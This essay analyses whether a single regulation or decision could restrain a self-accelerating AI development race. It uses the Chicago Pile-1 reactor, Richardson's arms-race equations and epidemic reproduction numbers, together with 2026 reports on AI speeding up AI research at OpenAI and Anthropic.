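# Whether one strong control measure can restrain a self-accelerating AI race

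## The question and the reactor comparison behind it

Chicago Pile-1 was the first nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi briefly let a chain reaction grow inside it, then shut it down by reinserting a neutron-absorbing rod. Some people who build AI now describe their field as a chain reaction, in which each more capable system helps produce the next, and they want an equivalent of the rod. The question is whether a single measure, such as one regulation or one company's or government's decision to hold back, could be enough.

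The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build the means to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September people inside the companies were calling for outside restraint, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not.

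### One rod in one pile

The pile was a heap of graphite bricks, many containing lumps of uranium, in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. A uranium atom that absorbs a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) may split and release two or three new neutrons. Some of those escape from the pile, some are absorbed by the graphite or impurities, and some split more atoms. The reaction's course depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron sets off. After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ neutrons.

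When *k* is below 1, every chain dies out. Uranium still emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself. That total is ten at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred at *k* = 0.99, and in both cases the pile settles at a steady level. When *k* is exactly 1, the pile is critical and the sum has no limit. Above 1, the pile is supercritical and the level climbs without outside input.

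Fermi's team could predict the threshold as they stacked the layers. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) reports that readings from a test foil near the centre rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. Plotting the readings against the size of the pile put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th, with strips of cadmium, which readily absorbs neutrons, already in place to keep *k* below 1.

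On the day, the physicist George Weil pulled the last cadmium rod out in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and told a colleague, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off" (U.S. Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982). With *k* at 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold and bringing the pile to roughly half a watt.

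The records do not quite agree on the numbers in this usual account. Fermi put the doubling time at about one minute with all the cadmium out, and a footnote in the Department of Energy history puts the start at 3:36 instead of 3:25, which would shorten the run to 17 minutes. In either version, Fermi had predicted the growth, and it was steady and slow enough for people to watch and interrupt.

Fermi also recorded that any one of the pile's several cadmium strips was enough to bring it below the critical point, which is the fact that matters most for the comparison with AI. At a reproduction factor of 1.0006, every 10,000 neutrons gave rise to 10,006, so a strip could end the growth by removing only six or seven more from each round.

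That tiny excess was manageable only because some neutrons arrive late. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons from fission are delayed, because they come from fragments of the split atom that go on decaying for a while afterwards. The rest, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which describes the pile at length for readers interested in AI, gives the pile a *k* of 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone. Each prompt burst therefore died away, and the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the whole 16,000-fold rise would have taken 1.4 seconds.

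The two cases lie very close together. An overall *k* of about 1.0066 would have been enough to turn the two-minute doubling into the tenth-of-a-second one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin at about 0.65 percent. Inside the margin, a person with a rod can steer. Beyond it the reaction outruns any human operator. (The supplement's word for what lies beyond is an explosion, which is loose for a heap of graphite: Yudkowsky puts the *k* of a nuclear weapon at around 2.3, and a runaway pile would more likely have burned or melted.)

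The delayed neutrons made control easy near the threshold. With a rod one centimetre out from the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official account of the bomb project. An operator could hold the level steady by adjusting the rod occasionally.

### How the comparison reached AI

The idea that AI progress might accelerate itself is older than the reactor comparison. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and he used the pile to lay out the possible answers.

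A factor below 1 produces a "fizzle", in which each gain makes the next one so much harder that progress peters out. A factor slightly above 1 produces "combustion", in which AI adds to economic growth gradually and people have some chance to react. An "explosion" needs a prompt factor well above 1, which means the AI can reinvest its gains at once by rewriting its own software or acquiring more machines, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Chip factories correspond to the delayed neutrons in a reactor because they are the slow step that leaves people time to react.

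In a footnote he disclaims any argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also pointed out that if you push a cadmium rod into a heap of uranium bricks, "the bricks will not try to shove ...". Firms, governments and capable AI systems may look for a way round anything that blocks what they want, and this difference matters a good deal to anyone hoping to slow a race.

Two years later, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguished two things that are easily confused, the reactor analogy and the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that the analogy concerns a single pile, which does little as bricks are added and then, past a threshold, reacts much faster than the people who stacked it can. The jump in weapons came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy.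 In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as potent as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to that change of energy source, so the history of the bomb gives no special reason to expect AI to arrive abruptly.

The 2025 *If Anyone Builds It* supplement draws a different lesson from the same afternoon. Chicago Pile-1 stood in the middle of a city with no containment building, and the supplement argues that the city was safe because Fermi understood the process well enough to predict it. It adds that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. If that is right, it is a reason not to be too confident in a control rod for AI, because Fermi's rod was useful to people who knew where the threshold was.

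None of these three texts is mainly about a race, and none proposes a rod as a policy. Both ideas came later, in comments that signatories added to the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind wrote "We need control rods for the intelligence explosion", as quoted in Deseret News (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and concluded that developers must coordinate to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 2013 comparison was mostly about the multiplying ability of AI systems to improve themselves, whereas Gao's is about that ability in the hands of rivals, none of whom will stop alone. Moorhouse wrote of rods in the plural and Gao asked for coordination, so neither called for a single rod.

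### Race, brake and hold

A race here means a competition in which two or more developers try to build more capable AI before the others do, and each has something to lose by coming later. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, identifies two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. They overlap because American companies compete with each other and also make up the American side of the race with China. A rule that slowed every American company equally would remove much of the competitive pressure among them but could leave the race between the countries as intense as before.

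A race accelerates itself when each advance sets off, on average, more than one further advance. That average is the race's multiplication factor, with advances in place of neutrons, and a race with a factor above 1 is supercritical in the same sense as the pile. Fermi could measure the pile's factor with a foil and a counter, but no such instruments exist for a race.

The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that the cadmium rods "acted as a brake" on the reaction. In an AI race, a brake is a measure that slows capability progress among those it binds, such as a law, an export restriction, a treaty or a company's own decision. It limits development, unlike what AI researchers call "control", which refers to techniques for containing a particular model.

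A brake holds if it keeps the whole race from accelerating for as long as intended. This standard is deliberately demanding. A brake that works perfectly on one company, halving its rate of progress, still fails to hold the race if the company's three rivals carry on as before.

"For as long as intended" matters because some people who want to restrain AI want to stop its development, some want to slow it or at least be able to, and others want to delay it for a stated time. In October 2025 a group of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The AI company Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from an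 option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040, Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

The same control measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the leading developers stop and everyone else needs three years to catch up, a one-year pause works as intended, because the frontier doesn't move until the pause is lifted. A ban meant to last until someone solves the safety problem fails in the fourth year if the problem is still unsolved. Someone can therefore consistently doubt that any single rule could stop AI permanently and think that one rule could delay it by a year.

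### Two arguments

The case that one brake can be enough runs roughly like this:

1. A few developers, all dependent on one scarce input, drive the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers building them.
2. Other developers mostly follow, using what the leaders publish, sell or fail to protect.
3. So a brake that holds those few developers, or that input, holds the race.
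4. Someone is able to apply such a brake in time.

The scarce input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that both need finite physical inputs that few actors have. They report that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) also sees significant leverage in frontier AI's reliance on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain. But he remains fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, even though he thinks it is more feasible than international restraint.

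The opposing case starts from the race itself:

1. The race feeds itself.
2. Any one measure binds only some of the developers and inputs.
3. The developers it leaves free continue at their own pace, or catch up and take the lead.
4. Even a measure that binds enough of them comes too late, or lapses too soon.
5. So one brake does not hold the race.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) supports the claim that rivalry reinforces itself. It describes how fear that China or the United States will dominate AI leads governments to remove whatever safeguards might slow them down. Abiri thinks this reasoning is mistaken, but a mistaken fear can still drive a race. Despite the likeness they found, Klyman and Piliero argue against relying on a single control measure, because tens of firms in several countries develop AI and very little can stop a model from spreading once a developer releases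 it openly. Anthropic said in 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

The argument that one control measure can restrain the race needs all of its premises to hold. The opposing argument can succeed even if some of its premises are false, because the measure fails if it either comes too late or leaves a fast rival unrestrained.

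Most of the disagreement is about what followers do when the leader stops. A developer a year behind the frontier may be behind because it relies on the leader's results, in which case it stalls soon after the leader does. Or it may have good researchers but too few chips, in which case it continues at its previous speed and reaches the old frontier a little later than it otherwise would. These two developers can look the same to outsiders before anyone has stopped. The reactor did not have this problem, because no part of it could sustain a reaction without the rest.

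Both cases also leave open how strongly the race feeds itself. If AI research is closer to a fizzle than to an explosion, a weak brake might be enough, or none might be needed. If its multiplication factor is well above 1, a brake that leaves out even a modest share of the developers may not be enough. So the first step is to identify what sustains a race between developers the way neutrons sustain a chain reaction.

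## What makes a technology race self-accelerating

At least three feedback loops could keep an AI race going. In the first, better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. In the second, one developer's advance pushes its rivals to spend more and take fewer precautions, and their advances then put pressure on the first developer. In the third, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy more compute for building still better AI. The first loop would run even with only one AI company, and the second would run even if AI didn't help with research.

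The loops also differ in speed. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the main delay when AI improves software is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. A better chip design takes many months to become working chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The software loop is therefore the closest thing in AI to a chain reaction on prompt neutrons, though it still leaves people months to react, at least at first.

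### The returns to research

Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends on the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is one half, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

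Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before it:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, the work and the speed both double, so every doubling takes equally long. The doublings get shorter when *r* is above 1, because the speed grows faster than the work, and longer when *r* is below 1. The table illustrates this for several values of *r*, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

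| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of a published range. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025) that *r* is about 1.2 but could be from 0.4 to 3.6. It also cites estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Both ranges lie mostly above 1 but include values below it. Forethought gives the software loop roughly even odds of accelerating on its own, which seems about as strong a conclusion as these estimates support.

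Forethought deliberately excluded obstacles such as regulation and conflict from those odds. This makes the estimate useful for judging a control measure, because it describes acceleration with no controls in place.

### Evidence from inside the companies

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, but no company has reached that point. The figures published in 2026 mostly measure how much of the work AI has taken over and how much faster the rest now goes.

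OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. But running time doesn't measure output, because an agent can run for eight hours and achieve nothing.

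OpenAI followed this in November with estimates of how often the agents succeed. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

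These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The success rate will rise, even if the agents are no better, when researchers learn what agents do badly and stop assigning it, and will fall when researchers assign more ambitious tasks. The figures also leave out the work that stays with people, such as deciding what to investigate. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced. So a doubled completion rate is good evidence that agents have improved, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

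For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

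METR's main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines scores on many tests. The doubling is a rough figure. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

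The AI Futures Project then used METR's result to estimate AI's own contribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 1.7 times the historical pace (on a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Because this figure is derived from METR's estimate, any error in that estimate carries over into it. The figure surprised the team, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, a company will have AI so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI.

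Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even if the speed-up of 1.7 is right, the race isn't necessarily supercritical. A pile at *k* = 0.99 turns every stray neutron into a hundred but never runs away. As an illustration, treat the progress people would make unaided as the stray neutrons, and suppose each step leads to *k* further steps through AI's help. Total progress is then 1/(1 − *k*) times the unaided amount, so a speed-up of 1.7 requires a *k* of only 0.41. However, a race whose *k* was rising towards 1 and beyond would also have a speed-up of 1.7 when *k* passed 0.41.

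Telling these apart requires a series of readings, like the one Fermi had from his layers. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming that AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May. If it was, the implied factor rose from 0.17 to 0.41 in six months, which would be worrying. But two readings, both partly guesswork, are weak evidence of a trend.

### What could hold research back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated what this implies about Anthropic. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so to double the overall pace through software alone, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If those two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software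 speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate of the required labour speedup to around ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, for how much the latest model sped up their own work. They answered with emoji reactions in a chat channel, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks even a sevenfold speed-up is implausible. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the chips available for experiments. By this model, if AI made a company's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 91 percent of those chips to losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would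 agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was to give up 30 percent of their team's compute. Losing that much would cut progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85 percent, of its former rate, and researchers could make up the difference by working 1.3 times faster. That speedup is far less than tenfold, partly because the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, and so left out any help GPT-5.2 already gave.

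If AI helped less than METR thought, something else must explain the rest of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive. When Tadepalli accounted for the growth in experiment compute, AI's estimated share of the acceleration fell below half.

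This seems a strong point, though it mostly changes the route of the feedback rather than removing it. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still led to the purchase. But a feedback loop that needs new chips in each cycle cannot continue with a fixed stock, so a limit on compute would affect it directly.

Scarce compute also raises the threshold for self-acceleration. In Greenblatt's model with the chips fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the rate of research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doublings then get shorter only if *r*, measured with labour and compute growing together, is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The estimate of 1.2 needs no such correction because it already covers thinking work alone. Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 3.5 may need it if the inputs behind it include compute, but the range includes both 1 and 1.8. Scarce compute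 therefore makes a self-accelerating software loop less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Tasks that resist automation are another kind of limit. If agents did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go ten times faster and then stop speeding up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In the six months before September, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

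Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less, and code output gives some idea of the gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to that figure and concluded only that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues dispute even that.

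The need for data from outside the labs may also limit progress. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI which excels at AI research would still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it could surpass the experts in those fields. Tadepalli notes that METR's findings don't bear on this because they concern only AI research. Such a limit would restrict what the software loop can produce, but the loop could keep running.

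The last objection is that returns fall as researchers use up the easy gains. *r* already accounts for part of this, because it is defined so that later doublings need more work than earlier ones. But *r* itself could also fall, and from 1.2 it would not have to fall far before acceleration turned into slowdown. Forethought guesses, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient (40 doublings) before it reached physical limits. But it also finds it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow after a thousandfold gain (ten doublings). Estimates of *r* come from past gains, so they can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

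Some of the recent acceleration could be temporary for a related reason. A lab that has just found a new training method can scale it up cheaply from a small base, making quick gains until the method costs as much as everything else the lab does. This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI's help probably mattered more in late 2025, though METR thought AI had since become the main cause.

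### Rivals and revenue

The loop between rivals has no accepted measure like *r*, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. It runs on both pressure and information. Abiri describes the pressure in an account of governments stripping away safeguards for fear of falling behind. On information, Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as an effort to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that knowledge of its advances would speed up other developers. Secrecy can limit the information rivals get, but it doesn't relieve the pressure, because a rival who hears that Anthropic has doubled its pace has a reason to hurry even without knowing how Anthropic did it.

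Google DeepMind may be an example of a rival responding to the leader without the leader's advantages. Tadepalli had stopped counting it as a serious contender because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would stay ahead. Then its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, did very well on benchmarks. He takes this as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide who leads. If he is right, it also suggests that competition can advance the frontier while the first loop is still fairly weak.

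Fear can make a company spend the money it has, but revenue can help it spend more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 for which he had data. Companies can spend this revenue on more compute, which can in turn bring in more revenue, and the rising growth rates make this loop appear to be accelerating.

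Faster growth in AI companies' combined revenue may not mean that the race is self-accelerating. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, and that total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if two companies start with equal revenue and grow at a constant 3.5 and 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 6.8 times in the first year, 8.3 in the second and 9.3 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The test is whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it makes up most of the total.

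Money also turns into compute slowly, because factories take time to build, but in the long run this loop could be the stronger one. Forethought reports that each doubling of chip research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. It gives a 75 percent chance of acceleration if AI takes over chip design as well as software research, and 90 percent if robots also build the factories. So the loops together could pass the threshold even if the software loop alone does not, just as rival companies that spur one another on might be supercritical together when none of them is alone.

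### Fuel and neutrons

The reactor's mathematics is a problematic model for a technology race because a reactor has two variables, *k* and the number of neutrons. The uranium, graphite and cadmium determine *k*, which determines how fast the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. The neutrons in Fermi's pile had practically no effect on *k*, so a cadmium strip worked equally well whether there were few of them or many. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one variable, capability, which determines its own growth rate. They have no separate variable like *k* for a control measure to adjust. Fire might be a better comparison, since it produces the heat that keeps it burning.

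The two kinds of model behave very differently near the threshold. At *k* = 0.999, a pile levels off at a thousand times its source. At 1.001, a single neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the growth continues. Two AI projects with an *r* of 0.999 and 1.001 would be almost impossible to tell apart because, by the formula above, each project's doubling time would change by less than 3 percent over 40 doublings. Unlike a chain reaction, AI progress does not die out below the threshold. At *r* = 0.8, on fixed compute, software efficiency still grows with roughly the fourth power of time.

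So progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, with no abrupt change at 1. Bringing a race just below critical therefore wouldn't let anyone relax the way Fermi could with his reactor.

The objection is weaker against the idea of a brake because it applies to the one-variable model. An actual race also depends on inputs other than capability, including chips, electricity, money, skilled people and legal permission to use them. A government or a company can restrict any of these without changing the models that already exist, so in that sense the race has an adjustable control.

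Unlike the effect of a control rod, the effect of a chip restriction depends on when it is imposed. The capability that AI developers have already gained makes each remaining chip more productive for research, so a restriction strong enough to slow progress to a tolerable pace this year may be too weak next year.

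## How strong and how wide one brake must be

During the First World War, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson served in a Quaker ambulance unit and began to describe the causes of war in equations. Two of them concern an arms race between a pair of countries, and they show in a simple form when one side can stop a race by itself. If the countries are A and B, with levels of armament *x* and *y*, then:

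d*x*/d*t* = *py* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *qx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each country's arms grow. Each country reacts to the other's arms, with strengths *p* and *q*. Its own arms hold it back, with strengths *a* and *b*, because they are expensive and people tire of paying for them. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, which would push the countries to arm even if neither had any weapons. (Richardson wrote *k* and *l* for *p* and *q*.)

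Suppose B adds one weapon and keeps it. A arms until its restraint balances its reaction, which leaves it with *p*/*a* more weapons than before. B then adds *q*/*b* weapons for each of those, or *pq*/*ab* in total. This is a multiplication factor much like the pile's. The race is stable when the factor is below 1, or when *ab* is greater than *pq*. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes this as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

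If both reactions are 1 and both restraints are 0.8, the race runs away, because the product of the restraints (0.64) is less than the product of the reactions (1). A alone can steady the race by raising its restraint above 1.25, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. B then slows down without having to agree to anything, because A gives it less to react to.

A brake only just strong enough to stop the race would still let arms levels settle high. With both grievances set at 1, a restraint of 1.3 in A leads to levels of 45 for A and 57.5 for B. A restraint of 2 brings them down to 3 and 5, though A still has less than B.

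The restraint A needs also depends on how much restraint B has. If B's restraint were 0.1 instead of 0.8, A's would have to exceed 10, and if B's were 0.01, A's would have to exceed 100. If B's restraint were zero, or if B's arms led it to build more arms whatever A did, no amount of restraint by A would be enough.

A one-off sacrifice doesn't work either. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, points out that a country which scraps all its weapons will start arming again if its rival still has some or if it still has a grievance. A has to change its continuing response. The equivalent for an AI company would be a standing limit on development, because deleting its best model would leave it free to build another.

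### More countries, and some evidence

Adding competitors can make a stable race unstable. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair is stable. For example, suppose each country has a restraint of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Two such countries settle down, because the product of their reactions, 0.36, is less than the product of their restraints, 1. Three do not, because each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its restraint of 1. One of the three can still stabilize the group by raising its restraint above 1.8. But with a fourth country of the same kind, no country can stabilize the group by raising its restraint alone, because the other three would race without it.

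Richardson tried his equations on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. From his fitted line, he put the balance point at about £195 million, so the race began only slightly above it. The excess was roughly £4, £10, £20, £44 and £94 million in successive years, at least doubling each time.

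The fit is striking, but it doesn't show that the two sides were reacting to each other. Smith points out that the same growth could come from processes inside each country, such as pressure from its arms industry, or from both countries reacting to a third. If German spending was growing for domestic reasons, a brake on French spending would not have slowed it. Later studies have found only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, around the time both became nuclear powers.

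Whether a race runs away also depends on what each side reacts to. In another version of the model, each country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, and the race always settles down if each side has some restraint. Since arms races do occur, Richardson concluded that this kind of rivalry could not fully explain them. By the same reasoning, AI companies that wanted only to avoid falling behind would not produce a runaway race unless something else drove it, such as AI's help with research.

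Delay can destabilize a race that would otherwise be stable. Faria and Martynyuk studied a version in which both countries act on old information, and found that arms levels swing up and down instead of settling if the delay exceeds a limit. They also found that an earlier analysis had put this limit three times too high. If the coefficients above are yearly rates, the limit is about nine months with a restraint of 1.3 in A and less than four months with a restraint of 5, so a stronger brake requires more up-to-date information.

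An arms race is an imperfect model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. The restraint in Richardson's model also fits AI poorly, because warships cost money to maintain, while a discovery about how to train models costs almost nothing to keep. A better model counts how many further advances each advance leads to, the way epidemiologists count the new infections each case causes.

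### When the brake binds only one bloc

Some diseases infect two kinds of animal, and vets may be able to vaccinate only one. The usual measure of a disease's spread, the average number of new infections that each infection causes, gives the effort needed if the same measures apply to every host. In *A new method for estimating the effort required*, Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003) proposed a different threshold, now called the type reproduction number, for control aimed at only some hosts.

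Suppose the AI race has two blocs, A and B, which could be companies, countries or alliances. A step is an advance that others can build on or feel they have to answer. If each step in A causes 1.1 more steps in A and 0.6 in B, while each step in B causes 0.7 more in B and 0.3 in A, then A would sustain a race by itself and B would not.

To find A's type reproduction number, start with one step in A and count the steps in A that follow from it, either directly or by way of B alone. A's own factor supplies 1.1 of them. The 0.6 steps in B lead to others within B, and each comes to 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 steps, making 2 steps in all. Each of these causes 0.3 steps in A, which adds another 0.6. The total is therefore 1.7, and the general formula, which Kuniya (2021) gives in *Structure of epidemic models*, is:

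A's number = A's own factor + (A's effect on B × B's effect on A) ÷ (1 − B's own factor)

If a brake cuts A's responses to its own steps and to B's steps by the same proportion, A's number falls by that proportion too. It drops below 1 when the cut exceeds 41 percent (1 − 1/1.7). According to *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2012), the same cut is enough if the brake instead reduces what A's steps set off in both blocs.

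The table varies B's own factor and keeps the other figures the same. The last column shows the cut needed if a common rule binds both blocs equally.

| B's own factor | A's number | Cut needed if the brake binds only A | Cut needed if it binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 41% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 66% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 19.1 | 95% | 32% |
| 1.2 | no limit | no cut is enough | 37% |

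As B becomes more self-sufficient, the common rule has to become only a little stricter, while the brake on A has to become far stricter and eventually stops working. At a factor of 1, each step in B leads to another step in B, so the race continues even if A shuts down. A brake must therefore cover enough of the race that the rest cannot sustain itself, and making the brake stronger cannot make up for covering too little.

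The choice of bloc therefore also matters. In the original example, even the strongest brake on B alone could not restrain the race, because A's own factor is 1.1.

B can also be a group of rivals. Suppose it consists of ten developers, and a step by any of them causes 0.3 more steps at the same developer and 0.1 at each of the other nine. No developer could keep the race going alone, but together they could, because the group's factor is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. A government that looked at these developers one at a time could wrongly conclude that it was safe to leave them all out of the control measure.

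Shuai and colleagues proved that in a connected system whose overall factor is above 1, extending control to more of the system always lowers the proportional cut needed. But a smaller cut for everyone may not mean less restriction overall. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a study of epidemic control, measures overall effort by multiplying the cut by the targeted group's share of the population. If A has half of the race's developers, a 41 percent cut in A amounts to 21 percent across the race, less than the 27 percent a common rule requires. When B's own factor is 0.9, the brake on A requires more overall effort than a common rule, 33 percent against 30. So restraining only the leader can mean less restriction overall, provided that the others depend on it.

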